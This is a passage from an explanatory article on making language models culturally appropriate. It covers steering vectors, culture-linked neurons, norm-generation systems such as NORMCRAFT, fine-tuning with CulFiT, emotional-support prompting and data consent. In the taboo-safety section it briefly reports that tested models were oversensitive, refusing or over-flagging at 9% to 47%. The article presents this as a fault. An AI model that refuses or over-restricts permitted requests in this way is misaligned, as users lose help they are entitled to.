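On general questions, the models never did better in the local language than in English. The average difference was −0.79, which would lower a 70% chance of answering correctly in English to about 51% in the local language. In Telugu and Nepali, the difference was −1.22 on general questions but only −0.27 on cultural ones, a knowledge gap of +0.95. The models still did worse in these languages than in English on cultural questions, but by much less than their results on general questions would predict. The knowledge gap was positive in 98% of the combinations of model and language.

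Even without any correction, the strongest models (GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6) scored higher on cultural questions in the local language in most cases.

Translation could explain part of this. The general questions were translated from English, while the cultural ones come from local sources and Claude Sonnet 4 translated them into English. If translation makes a question slightly harder, English has an unfair advantage on the general questions and the local language has one on the cultural questions. That alone would produce a positive knowledge gap. Models may also have seen some of the local exam questions in their original language during training. Zhang and colleagues had native speakers check the English translations and kept only the good ones, which reduces the translation problem but not the effect of having seen the questions in training.

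This study suggests that the choice of language can help even when the question names the country. It doesn't measure the explicit–implicit gap, because its cultural questions named the country in both languages. With a current model and a widely used language, asking in that language is worth trying first, but with a weaker model or a language with little text online, English is worth testing as well.

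### How steering works

As a model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, called activations, that the next layer uses. A steering vector is a direction that a developer adds to these numbers to shift the output. Veselovsky and colleagues built theirs in three steps:

1. Collect questions that the model answers locally when the prompt names the country, and record the activations at the end of each prompt.
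2. Do the same for the questions without the country, where the model gives the other answer.
3. Subtract the second average from the first.

At layer *j*, the vector and its effect are

$$v^{(j)} = \bar{h}^{(j)}_{\text{named}} - \bar{h}^{(j)}_{\text{unnamed}}, \qquad \tilde{h}^{(j)} = h^{(j)} + \alpha v^{(j)}$$

where $\bar{h}$ is an average activation, *h* is the activation while the model writes, and α is the strength. Suppose a layer had only two numbers. If the averages were (3, 5) with Turkey named and (2, 1) without, the vector would be (1, 4). Adding it at strength 2 to an activation of (2, 2) would give (4, 10). A negative strength pushes the other way, and in this experiment it made answers more American.

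The researchers steered Gemma-2-9B, usually somewhere between the 21st and 27th of its 42 layers. The table shows how often the model chose the local answer. The middle column gives the results for a vector made only from the questions about names.

| Task | No country named | Names vector | Country named |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names | 55% | 77% | 91% |
| Cities | 47% | 90% | 100% |
| Questions from CulturalBench | 74% | 80% | 88% |
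| Model-written questions on food, customs and laws | 48% | 62% | 84% |

Guessing between two options would score 50%, so the unaided model did no better than chance, or barely better, on three of the tasks. The names vector also worked on cities and customs, which suggests it captured something broader than names. But it never did as well as naming the country.

The vector might also only steer the model away from the American answer, so the researchers tested it with five options from five cultures. With a vector for each culture, the share of local answers rose from 42% to 72% for Bangladesh and from 29% to 53% for Turkey, but only from 23% to 31% for France. Naming the country produced local answers 84 to 91% of the time across the five cultures. Steering therefore does more than avoid American answers, but it is much less effective when the options come from several countries.

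Sample outputs show the same weakness. The researchers asked in English for a recipe for a local dish. The French vector produced cassoulet and the American one clam chowder, but the Turkish one produced muhammara, which the model described as Syrian. When asked for a traditional dance, the model with the Bangladeshi vector chose Bharatanatyam, which comes from Tamil Nadu in India. The vectors seem to have steered the model to the right region more reliably than to the right country.

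### Stereotypes, faithfulness and side effects

Steering did better in open-ended writing. Steered replies were more varied than replies to prompts that named the country, and in most languages only slightly less varied than replies to prompts that named no country. GPT-4o also compared pairs of replies and picked the more stereotyped one and, separately, the one more faithful to the culture. The scores appear to be the share of comparisons in which it picked each kind of reply, with many ties.

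| Language | Stereotyped: named | Stereotyped: steered | Faithful: named | Faithful: steered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bengali | 12.5% | 11.4% | 18.3% | 45.6% |
| Russian | 15.8% | 8.9% | 20.6% | 25.0% |
| French | 19.2% | 26.7% | 16.9% | 30.6% |
| English | 40.3% | 15.6% | 14.7% | 16.4% |
| Turkish | 22.2% | 10.3% | 26.7% | 20.0% |

Veselovsky and colleagues conclude that steered replies are less stereotyped and more faithful. The averages support this, but only two of the ten comparisons show differences outside the margins of error. Steered replies had fewer stereotypes in English and were more faithful in Bengali. The researchers acknowledge that no readers from these cultures judged the replies. A judge that could not tell a Turkish dish from a Syrian one would miss one of steering's main faults.

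Steering made the model worse at other tasks. Its score on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, fell by 8 to 11 points from 65%. On MMLU, a broad set of exam questions, it fell by about 2 to 4 points from 69%. Even the American vector lowered both scores, so some of the damage probably comes from disturbing the activations, whichever culture the vector represents.

### Steering with readable features

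A developer can see how such a vector changes the output but not what it contains. *Steering LLMs for Culturally Localized Generation* (Khanuja, Liu and colleagues, 2026) builds vectors from parts that people can inspect. It uses sparse autoencoders, additional networks that re-express a model's activations as thousands of features, most of them inactive for any given text. One feature in Gemma-2-9B responds to olives and olive oil, and is especially active for Greece, Italy, Spain and Turkey. Another responds to tea and is active for 18 of the 22 countries in the study.

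Their method, CuE (short for Cultural Embeddings), starts with about 200 statements on each country, half from an existing database and half written by GPT-4.1. The researchers record how strongly each feature responds to each statement, then rank the features by mutual information:

$$I(A;C) = \sum_{a,c} P(a,c)\,\log\frac{P(a,c)}{P(a)\,P(c)}$$

Here *A* is the strength of the feature and *C* is the country. The result is 0 if the feature gives no information about the country, and it increases the more the feature helps to identify the country. They average the best features for each country, subtract the average for the other countries, and convert the difference back into a steering vector.

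They compared steering against a prompt that named the target country, such as one beginning "I am from Thailand". Two judge models chose between the replies, and a disagreement counted as a tie. On faithfulness, Gemma-2-9B's steered replies won 48% of comparisons and lost 24%. On rarity, meaning how uncommon the cultural content was, they won 53% and lost 17%. Replies that used both the steering vector and the country's name won 55% of comparisons on faithfulness and 59% on rarity against replies that used the name alone.

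Results varied by country. Steering alone won 19 of 25 comparisons on faithfulness for Thailand and lost three. For Egypt it won five and lost 11, but when the country was also named, it won 13 and lost five. The researchers suggest that the Egyptian vector carries relevant knowledge but doesn't identify the country by itself. That could also explain why steering with the Turkish vector produced a Syrian recipe.

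These results probably overstate the benefit of steering. For each country, the researchers picked the weakest setting that kept the text fluent and scored higher than the plain prompt on cultural faithfulness. They appear to have used the same requests for the final comparison, which would mean steering had already beaten the plain prompt on a version of that test. The prompt "I am from Thailand" is also minimal, and asking for less familiar details might have closed much of the gap in rarity. Khanuja and colleagues did not measure stereotyping, although they warn that too much steering could produce caricatures.

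Vectors made from language alone have done much worse than those built from cultural examples. Al Ghussin, Gurgurov and colleagues (2026), in *DFKI-MLT at SemEval-2026 TASK 7*, used ordinary translated sentences and subtracted average activations for other languages from those for the target language. Accuracy on cultural questions rose by at most 1.5 percentage points for any one place, and fell in some cases. One vector had to serve several Spanish-speaking countries, so it could not distinguish Mexico from Spain. Veselovsky and colleagues also tried subtracting activations for English questions from those for their translations, and gained only about 7 points on average.

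The DFKI team also found that its cultural prompt changed the format of the answer. When asked with a plain prompt about a popular snack at amusement parks in Azerbaijan, the model gave a short answer, "Somsa/Samsa". With the cultural prompt, it wrote a sentence about pakhlava, a sweet pastry. The strict scoring was more likely to reject this answer, even though it was plausible. Some apparent failures of cultural prompting may therefore be due to the scoring method.

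### Neurons linked to culture

Other researchers have looked for individual neurons that carry cultural knowledge. Namazifard and Galke (2025), in *Isolating Culture Neurons in Multilingual Large Language Models*, recorded how often each neuron was active on texts from six cultures. They kept the neurons that were active mainly for a few cultures, then removed any that were also specific to the matching language. On average, 56.7% remained, mostly in the upper layers. Switching these neurons off made the models worse at predicting text from the matching culture but had little effect on text from the other cultures. This suggests culture and language are partly separable inside a model.

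Yamamoto, Kumon and colleagues (2025), in *Neuron-Level Analysis of Cultural Understanding in Large Language Models*, used a different measure. For a neuron with activation *n*, they calculated

$$s = n\,\frac{\partial P}{\partial n}$$

where *P* is the probability of the answer. This estimates how much *P* would fall if the neuron were off. They excluded neurons that merely responded to a country's name or to the question format. Turning off fewer than 1% of neurons cut Qwen3-14B's score on everyday cultural questions from 66% to 36%, but its score on a test of recognising paraphrases fell by only about one point. In Llama 3.1 8B, the same treatment also cut a common-sense score from 77% to 52%, so the neurons are not purely cultural. Neurons specific to one culture often mattered for its relatives too. Turning off those for Mexico hurt answers about Mexico most, and Spain was usually among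 the next most affected.

The two studies disagree on where the neurons are. Yamamoto and colleagues found them mainly in the lower and middle layers, and could not reproduce Namazifard and Galke's upper-layer result in a Gemma model. In their tests, the neurons selected by the earlier method had almost no effect on scores. Yamamoto and colleagues suggest that those neurons may respond to typical word patterns instead of cultural knowledge. The studies also disagree on whether any neurons serve all cultures. Namazifard and Galke found none, but their method could not have found any, because it selects neurons that favour a few cultures.

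In *Entangled in Representations*, Yu, Jeong and colleagues (2025) inserted the activations from a model's answer into a second prompt, which made the model list related cultural items. They then measured how much one culture's distinctive items also appeared under another. They found signs that models merge cultures into more dominant ones, though less so for cultures with little text online, probably because the models contain too little information about those cultures to mix them up with others.

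This research can help explain failures, but it does not yet give developers a reliable way to steer a model toward a particular culture. Turning neurons off shows that a model depends on them, but it provides little evidence about whether turning them up would make Anita's letter more suitable.

### Choosing a method

Developers can draw on a model's knowledge in at least four ways. For Anita's leave application, they would look like this:

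- **Naming the country:** "I live in India. Write a leave application for my cousin's wedding."
- **Describing the situation:** "I'm a clerk in a government office in Lucknow. Write a short, formal leave application to my superior for my cousin's wedding."
- **Giving samples:** "Here are two leave applications that my office has approved. Write mine in the same style."
- **Steering:** The prompt stays the same, and the developer adds a vector while the model writes.

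The first prompt might produce "In our Indian culture, family is everything", which would be absurd in a letter to Mr Sharma. The second describes the office and the reader, and the third can also show habits that Anita might not think to mention.

| Method | Access needed | Cost | Risk of caricature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naming the country | The prompt | A few words | High in stories and other open-ended writing |
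| Describing the situation | The prompt | A sentence or two from the user | Probably lower, because the details concern the task |
| Giving samples | The prompt and suitable texts | Collecting texts, and a longer prompt | Probably low, though the model may copy one writer's quirks |
| Steering | The model's internal activations | Examples and tuning for each model, and some lost accuracy | Mixed, and likely to rise with strength |

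None of these studies compared all four methods, so the middle two ratings in the last column are judgements. The closest evidence for samples is Veselovsky and colleagues' finding that one local word can reduce the gap, and a word such as "baklava" is a much cruder clue than a real letter. Old leave applications used as samples may mention colleagues' illnesses or family troubles, so the developer should first remove these details to protect their privacy.

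Developers can also use samples to steer a model. *Can Dialects Be Steered Like Languages?* (2026) describes a vector made from pairs of sentences, one in an Arabic dialect and the other in Modern Standard Arabic. A developer could try the same method with approved office letters and plain versions of them, to target a style of writing instead of a nation. *Scenario-based Probing and Steering Cultural Values in Large Language Models* builds vectors for values from pairs of choices in described dilemmas, again without naming a country.

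The strength of steering can also vary as the model writes. In *Compositional Activation Steering Across Languages and Behaviors with Contextual Gates*, Gurgurov, Maurya and colleagues (2026) trained a mechanism that adjusts it to the text. This worked better than constant steering or prompting and preserved more general knowledge. They tested it on languages and behaviours, not cultures, but the idea suits text such as a letter, where the request needs deference but the dates don't.

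For most products, describing the situation is the best start. It works with any model, costs little and lets the user correct a wrong detail. Samples are worth adding when style matters and good ones exist. Steering makes sense mainly for a developer who runs an open-weight model, serves one community at scale and has the resources to test for side effects.

Whether developers use prompting or steering, they should again test requests where culture is irrelevant. If the model adds a remark about spices to a spreadsheet formula, the prompt or vector is too strong. A model that breaks a norm even when the prompt describes the situation in detail probably lacks that norm. This is not certain, because steering sometimes drew out content that naming the country had not.

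## Supplying norms a model lacks through guidance or training

Before supplying a norm or paying for training, a developer should check whether the model really lacks the norm or just isn't using it.

### Missing or unused?

*INCLUDE-2.0* (2026) tests whether a model knows a fact by asking the same question in English and in the local language. If the model fails in both, the researchers call the item "knowledge-dark", meaning the model probably lacks the fact. If it succeeds in only one language, it has the fact but can't retrieve it in the other. A single failure in each language could still be due to chance, so a tester should try several wordings.

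*Do Language Models Understand Igbo Culture?* (2026) made a similar comparison using free-form answers from eight models. For six, switching from English to Igbo made no significant difference to the accuracy or richness of the cultural content. Only Gemini 2.0 Flash showed better cultural knowledge in Igbo. The quality of the language fell significantly in five of the eight models, but the content was already weak in English, so poor Igbo can't explain most of that weakness.

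A vague question can also make a model look ignorant. In *What Users Leave Unsaid* (2026), researchers rewrote Korean users' questions about pictures to spell out what the users wanted. Missing cultural knowledge accounted for 12.7% of errors before the rewriting and 19.0% of those that remained. One picture showed orange bags beside a rural road, which models took for wasp traps or safety markers. Korean drivers know that the bags hold sand for snowy days, but rewording the question can't give a model that fact.

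Other models can identify a norm but still break it. *The "Knowledge-Behavior Gap" in Cultural Taboo Safety of Large Language Models* (2026) sorts results by whether a model recognises a taboo when asked and whether it follows the taboo in an ordinary reply. GPT-4o-mini and Qwen3-8B both broke taboos they had recognised. Making models more cautious would be a poor remedy, because all the models tested were already oversensitive, at rates from 9% to 47%.

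*Culture-Aware Machine Translation in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a better remedy. Models first list and explain the culture-specific items in a sentence, then use that list to translate it. In a preliminary trial, this improved translations across several models. Because the models wrote the lists themselves, they must already have had at least some of the knowledge.

These results suggest a sequence of checks:

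| What happens | Likely cause | What to try |
|---|---|---|
| The model fails direct questions in both languages | Missing knowledge | Supply the norm |
| It succeeds in one language only | Poor access | Ask in that language |
| It answers direct questions but breaks the norm in a reply | Unused knowledge | Have it list the relevant norms first |
| It breaks the norm even when the prompt contains it | Poor application | Use a stronger model or train this one |

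### How NORMCRAFT works

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *NORMCRAFT*, give the job of listing norms to a separate model. The system has three steps:

1. A norm generator reads the user's request and writes up to three norms that bear on it. It does not answer the request.
2. A program adds these norms to the request, with a warning that they may be incomplete or wrong.
3. A second model, the responder, writes the reply.

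In symbols,

$$\hat{n} = G(x), \qquad \hat{y} = R(x, \hat{n})$$

where *x* is the request, *G* the generator, $\hat{n}$ the norms, *R* the responder and $\hat{y}$ the reply. Only the generator needs training. The responder stays unchanged, so a developer can replace it without starting again.

The training material came from short statements of norms in existing datasets. Claude Sonnet 4.6 turned each statement into scenes in which someone follows the norm, breaks it or has not yet acted. In one scene, based on the custom of removing shoes in Israeli homes, a visitor notices a pile of shoes by the door and hesitates. The generator must output the same norm whatever the visitor does next, which should stop it from treating any behaviour in a scene as the local custom.

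The final set had 1,290 examples based on 610 norms from 124 countries and regions, an average of about five norms per place. Training a generator with 9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) took 37 minutes on one graphics processor.

In one example, a guest in Iran should decline an offer of more food before accepting. Sakhaeirad and colleagues described two refusals before the guest accepts. Hosts may well differ, but the generator was given only one version, and the researchers caution that nobody has independently validated these statements as national generalisations.

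### What NORMCRAFT gained

The researchers tested the system on 483 questions from SafeWorld, 1,885 requests for advice from CultureBank, and 2,315 multiple-choice social studies questions from SOCIAL. For the first two datasets, GPT-5.6-Luna compared each reply with a reference norm. Coverage is the share of replies with at least one claim that matches the norm. Faithfulness is the average share of a reply's cultural claims that match. If a reply makes four cultural claims and one matches, it counts fully towards coverage but scores 25% for faithfulness.

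The responder in this table is a Qwen3.5 model with 4 billion parameters. All figures are percentages.

| Method | SafeWorld coverage | SafeWorld faithfulness | CultureBank coverage | CultureBank faithfulness | SOCIAL accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responder alone | 52.4 | 31.7 | 81.3 | 17.2 | 94.0 |
| Norms retrieved by keyword | 50.9 | 30.8 | 45.3 | 13.5 | 93.9 |
| Fine-tuned responder | 58.8 | 39.1 | 78.7 | 34.9 | 83.5 |
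| Untrained generator | 72.7 | 43.4 | 67.7 | 18.6 | 94.6 |
| Untrained generator with three examples | 74.1 | 49.3 | 74.9 | 23.7 | 94.8 |
| NORMCRAFT | 76.8 | 53.2 | 81.6 | 28.1 | 97.7 |

On SafeWorld, the untrained norm generator accounts for 20 of the 24 points gained in coverage. Coverage rose from 52.4% to 75.4% even when the small responder model served as its own untrained norm generator. The model evidently already contained much of the knowledge that its replies had lacked. Training the generator did more for faithfulness, meaning that fewer of the norms in the replies were irrelevant.

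Human ratings support guiding the responder more clearly than they support training the generator that writes the guidance. Two annotators scored replies to 50 SafeWorld questions without knowing which system had written them. NORMCRAFT's coverage was 73%, compared with 51% for the responder alone. The untrained generator, given three examples, scored 75%, but its difference from NORMCRAFT could easily be chance. A developer could therefore start with three good examples in a prompt and train a generator only if the results fall short.

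The SafeWorld gains probably overstate what users would notice. For the largest group of questions, the generator received instructions stating that the conduct violated a norm, and its task was to identify the norm. The responder working alone did not get this hint, and a deployed system would not either. On CultureBank, where the instructions did not include such a hint, NORMCRAFT raised coverage by only 0.3 points, though it raised faithfulness by 11.

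The same generator helped all 14 responders tested on SafeWorld, which came from five model families. Coverage rose by 36 points for the smallest Qwen model and 13.5 for the largest. On SOCIAL, the largest Qwen model's accuracy fell from 99.3% to 98.9%, so a strong model may gain little from the extra call. Zhang, Li and colleagues did not measure how much delay or running cost the call adds.

### When sunscreen advice should mention clothing

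In the paper's opening example, a user asks for advice about sunscreen. When the generator supplies norms, the responder also recommends culturally appropriate clothing. This addition could be thoughtful or presumptuous, depending on who is asking and why.

Suppose Anita writes: "I'm spending a week in Muscat. What sunscreen should I take?" An invented reply with guidance might be:

> I'd suggest a broad-spectrum sunscreen of at least SPF 30. Loose, long sleeves will also help, and you'll need them and a headscarf if you visit the Grand Mosque.

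The addition is useful because Anita is a visitor, the clothes also protect her from the sun, and the advice concerns a place she might visit. If she had written, "I live in Muscat and my sunscreen stings my eyes", the model would be lecturing her about her own city by adding the same advice. It would be worse if the model had guessed her religion from her name.

The clothing advice would raise the coverage score in both cases, because coverage counts matching norms whether or not the user needed them. A sensible rule is for the responder to mention a norm only when it could change what the user does and she is unlikely to know it already. The responder should also tie the norm to a place or occasion rather than to her identity. A tester can check this with pairs of requests like Anita's, one where mentioning the norm helps and one where it is intrusive.

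### Fine-tuning with CulFiT

Fine-tuning changes the model itself, so it needs no extra call for each request. Feng, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *CulFiT*, trained models to correct their own cultural mistakes. They took statements from three existing collections, CANDLE, CultureAtlas and CultureBank, and proceeded as follows:

1. A model groups related statements into a paragraph and writes questions that the paragraph can answer.
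2. It writes a reference answer from the paragraph, while the model in training answers from memory.
3. It splits both answers into single facts and notes which facts are missing from the second answer or contradicted by it.
4. It turns these notes into a critique and translates the material into languages relevant to the culture.
5. The model in training receives the question, its own answer and the critique, and learns to produce the reference answer.

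A further stage trains the model on preferences between pairs of answers. To choose these pairs, the researchers calculated

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

where *P* is the share of the model's facts that match the reference and *R* is the share of the reference's facts that the model included. Suppose the reference answer about a haldi has four facts, and the model gives five, three of which match. Then *P* is 0.60, *R* is 0.75 and $F_1$ is 0.67. The researchers used answers that scored below 0.70, so this one would qualify. Including better answers made the results worse, perhaps because the differences within each pair became too small to learn from.

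The first stage used about 45,000 examples and the second about 16,000 pairs. The version based on Llama-3.1-8B rose from 66.5% to 73.1% on CulturalBench's multiple-choice questions. It gained an average of 3.4 points on BLEnD's short-answer questions across 16 countries and regions. Scores rose by 7.7 points for West Java and 4.1 for Ethiopia, though Ethiopia's still reached only 12.3%. Britain's rose by 6.8, so the benefit did not go mainly to the places where the model was weakest. Scores fell by 1.8 points for South Korea in the Llama version and by 1.3 for Algeria in a version based on Qwen. Larger gains on CANDLE500 are less convincing because CANDLE also supplied training material.

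The reward is unreliable when the reference answers are wrong. One answer in the accompanying test, about rules on the hijab, describes the Unified Leadership in Gaza as a "Palestinian jihadist group", but it was a coalition of mostly secular factions during the uprising of the late 1980s. A model that described it correctly would lose marks. *C-Mining* (2026) likewise found that the quality of the starting material was the main influence on results. Training the same underlying model on each of three earlier sources of cultural data gave scores from 30% to 40% on the hard version of CulturalBench.

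### What fine-tuning can damage

Feng and colleagues found no loss of general ability, and their models improved slightly on three tests of common sense and reasoning. In *The Culture Funnel* (2026), however, further fine-tuning on cultural data lowered three of five reported scores, one of them by 5 points. The researchers warn that small cultural datasets can make a model memorise its examples and forget other tasks. They instead add tags with cultural and other information to the ordinary training data, which leaves the mix of examples unchanged.

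Fine-tuning did another kind of damage in the NORMCRAFT experiments. After the responder learned to write open-ended advice, its accuracy on multiple-choice questions fell from 94.0% to 83.5%, mainly because it no longer answered in the right format. The model may have kept the knowledge, but a product that relied on short, fixed answers would still fail.

Training a model on several cultures at once can also make them interfere with each other. *Mind the Gap in Cultural Alignment* (2026) describes CultureManager, which gives each culture its own adapter, a small set of additional weights, and chooses an adapter for each request. Separate adapters reduce interference, but the system has to choose the right culture before it can reply. It trains on task-specific data because general cultural training had transferred poorly to tasks such as detecting offensive language.

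The most worrying loss is of differences between people. Zhang, Xu and Zhang (2026), in *Aligned but Flattened*, fine-tuned six small models on World Values Survey answers from 14 countries. They then had each model answer as people of different nationalities, ages and social classes. They measured diversity as

$$D = \text{average of } \bigl(1 - S(y_i,y_j)\bigr)$$

where $y_i$ and $y_j$ are answers to the same question by personas from two countries, and *S* is their similarity. On a scale from 0 to 100, real respondents scored 37.9. The models scored between 17.5 and 31.2 before training and below 11 afterwards, although their answers had moved closer to people's on average. One version of Gemma-2 scored 0.5, which means that its Nigerians and New Zealanders gave practically identical answers.

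In the survey, 54% of respondents trusted people of other nationalities "somewhat", but nearly all the fine-tuned models answered "Do not trust very much" every time. As in other value surveys, a middling answer scores fairly well on average. Some of the loss of variety may come from how the researchers collected the answers, but the drop after training is large, so anyone who fine-tunes for culture should report a measure of variety alongside accuracy.

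### Emotional support for caregivers

Emotional support is a demanding use for these methods because advice that ignores a family's expectations can leave someone feeling worse. In *Cultural Prompting Improves the Empathy and Cultural Responsiveness of GPT-Generated Therapy Responses*, Xie, Zhai and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of a single added instruction on replies to Chinese American family caregivers. They told the model to consider the caregivers' Chinese background and use fitting language, values and ways of communicating.

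Six people who had worked with such caregivers invented 144 messages in Chinese, and the researchers chose 45 with rich cultural content. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 answered with and without the instruction. The 36 raters were members of the Chinese American community, not clinicians, and didn't know which version they were reading. The table gives average ratings without and then with the instruction. The effect sizes (*d*) are calculated from the published averages and standard deviations.

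| Rating | GPT-4o | *d* | DeepSeek-V3 | *d* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cultural competence (1–7) | 4.01 → 5.00 | 0.61 | 4.08 → 4.26 | 0.11 |
| Cultural relevance (1–5) | 2.96 → 3.63 | 0.59 | 2.98 → 3.22 | 0.22 |
| Empathy (1–5) | 3.52 → 3.94 | 0.43 | 3.39 → 3.41 | 0.02 |

All three gains were statistically significant for GPT-4o, but none were for DeepSeek. Using a different statistic, the researchers report larger effect sizes of 0.66 to 0.74 for GPT-4o. Those figures are doubtful because the same table lists an effect of 0.43 on empathy for DeepSeek with a *p*-value of 0.98, and a *p*-value that high would normally mean almost no effect.

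Nineteen raters liked GPT-4o with the instruction best, and five preferred GPT-4o without it. In one example, the reply without the instruction called a decision about the user's mother "very difficult". The reply with the instruction recognised the user's "sense of duty and filial piety" and said that any decision would reflect care for the mother. This second reply may comfort someone torn between duty and exhaustion, but it could add to the guilt of someone who doesn't see caregiving as a duty.

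Xie and colleagues conclude that the instruction increased empathy by making replies more culturally responsive. Ratings of empathy and cultural responsiveness did rise together, but the same people gave both at the same time, so a generally better reply could have raised both. The raters were mostly well educated and had lived in the United States for 21 years on average. The researchers excluded messages without much cultural content, so the study can't show whether the instruction helps with an ordinary complaint about hospital bills.

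### Support across four cultures

Liu, Arnaout and colleagues (2026), in *Tailored Emotional LLM-Supporter*, compared more elaborate instructions. Their dataset, CultureCare, has 462 Reddit posts by people in distress who identified with Arabic, Chinese, German or Jewish culture. Annotators from each culture marked the passages with cultural significance. Three small models then replied under five conditions:

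- as an ordinary Reddit user;
- as someone from the poster's culture;
- with guidelines from a checklist of cross-cultural counselling skills;
- with the annotators' cultural notes on the post;
- with the role, guidelines and notes combined.

OpenAI's o3-mini scored the replies from 1 to 5. The researchers report averages but no effect sizes.

| Cultural awareness | Reddit user | Same culture | Guidelines | Notes | Combined |
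|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aya-Expanse-8B | 3.37 | 3.51 | 3.69 | 3.59 | 4.16 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 3.12 | 3.26 | 3.30 | 3.34 | 3.53 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 3.24 | 3.61 | 3.49 | 3.44 | 3.77 |

Having the models play someone from the same culture raised cultural awareness a little but did not improve emotional support. The researchers write that this role did worse than the guidelines or the notes, but it did better than either for Llama's cultural awareness. The combined instructions scored highest for all three models, although they did not help Llama with German posts (2.58, against 2.67 for the Reddit user).

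Members of each culture also judged the replies, two per culture in the main comparison. In all 12 combinations of model and culture, the condition they ranked highest for cultural awareness included the annotators' notes. This again suggests that the models had knowledge they weren't using, since they could often respond well once someone had shown them which details mattered. A live service would have no such notes, so another model would have to write them, and its mistakes would carry over into the reply.

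Two clinical psychologists assessed 200 replies for safety and for use in training students. They agreed that 80% of the models' replies avoided adding to the person's distress, compared with 28% of the top-voted Reddit replies. They considered 46% of the models' replies strong examples for teaching and another 42% usable after revision. Top-voted Reddit replies are a weak baseline, and the psychologists warned that a model could miss signs of a clinical emergency.

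The paper's own example shows how an adapted reply can go wrong. A 17-year-old from Sudan writes that stigma rules out therapy and asks about boxing as an outlet for anger. One reply begins by explaining that men in Arab cultures "are expected to be stoic", which the teenager almost certainly knows already. The reply should have used the norm to guide its suggestion that he talk to someone he trusts, without stating it.

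Prompting may also fall short when the model knows little about how a culture expresses feeling. In *Multilingual, Not Multicultural*, Lee, Sim and colleagues (2025) rewrote English conversations around Korean ideas such as *jeong*, a deep attachment that grows between people, and *han*, a lasting sorrow mixed with resentment. Leading multilingual models did worse on these than on the English originals. EXAONE, a model developed mainly for Korean, gave more culturally appropriate replies. The researchers point to its pretraining data, though its post-training could also have contributed.

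### Retrieving, generating or training

A developer can also store verified norms in a searchable database and retrieve the relevant ones for each request. The table compares this method with the other two. The ratings are judgements, because no study has compared all three under equal conditions.

| | Retrieved norms | Generated norms | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | Collecting and checking entries, plus a search per request | A few examples or a short training run, plus an extra model call per request | Thousands of examples and retesting, but no extra call |
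| Correcting a mistake | Edit the entry | Easy to see the wrong norm, harder to stop it recurring | Retrain and test again |
| Small communities | Good if members write the entries | Poor if the generator has learned little about them | Poor unless the new data cover them |
| Risk of fixing one version | Low if entries record disagreement and dates | Moderate | High, as the loss of variety in survey answers suggests |

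Retrieval did badly in the NORMCRAFT experiments, even lowering CultureBank coverage from 81% to 45%. But the store held only 2,016 statements about 124 countries and regions, so a search would often have returned something about the wrong place or situation. The result shows that irrelevant norms do harm, but it is weak evidence about how well retrieval would work with a store that one community has written for one purpose.

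For Anita's office, a page of norms written by clerks would probably work better than the other methods. It could record that older officers expect "Respected Sir" while some younger ones prefer "Dear Sir", and the clerks could update it when habits change. Generated norms suit a general assistant that can't know in advance which culture will come up. Fine-tuning makes more sense when a model fails across a whole language or tradition and good data exist. Steering is less suitable for a missing norm because it mostly draws on what the model has already learned. Merely naming the culture can bring out stereotypes.

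### Who supplies the norms, and on what terms

Much of this material comes from people who weren't trying to teach a model. The CultureBank questions in the NORMCRAFT tests draw on 1,051 TikTok records and 834 from Reddit. CultureCare uses public Reddit posts. Someone who describes depression to strangers in the hope of comfort has not agreed to supply test data, although an ethics committee approved the study and the researchers stress that the forum is anonymous. The invented messages in the caregiver study avoid this problem because the six partners wrote them for the study and exposed nobody's private distress.

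Material from public websites also favours people who post there. Madva, Srivatsa and colleagues (2026) write in *Rethinking Indic AI from a Lens of Cultural Heritage Preservation* that most models learn about India from translations of English data collected mainly in cities. Such data can miss differences even within one language. For example, the Kannada word for money is *duddu* in Bengaluru but *rokka* in Dharwad. Madva and colleagues propose building models from the knowledge of native communities, including traditions close to extinction.

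Developers and the people who supply norms need an agreement before anyone collects data. If clerks in Lucknow supply letters and norms, they should know which products will use the material, whether they will receive payment or credit, and who can see the original letters. The group should be able to keep some material out, such as a family's prayers, and to correct how the developer describes its customs. One clerk's consent doesn't cover colleagues mentioned in a letter.

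The choice of method limits what a developer can honestly promise clerks about withdrawing their letters. If a clerk withdraws a letter from a searchable store, the developer can delete it that afternoon. Once a model has trained on the letter, deleting the file doesn't change the model, and the only way to reliably remove the letter's influence is to retrain without it. Retraining might take less than an hour for a small norm generator, but for a large model it could cost so much that the developer would never do it. The developer should explain this to the clerks before they sign.
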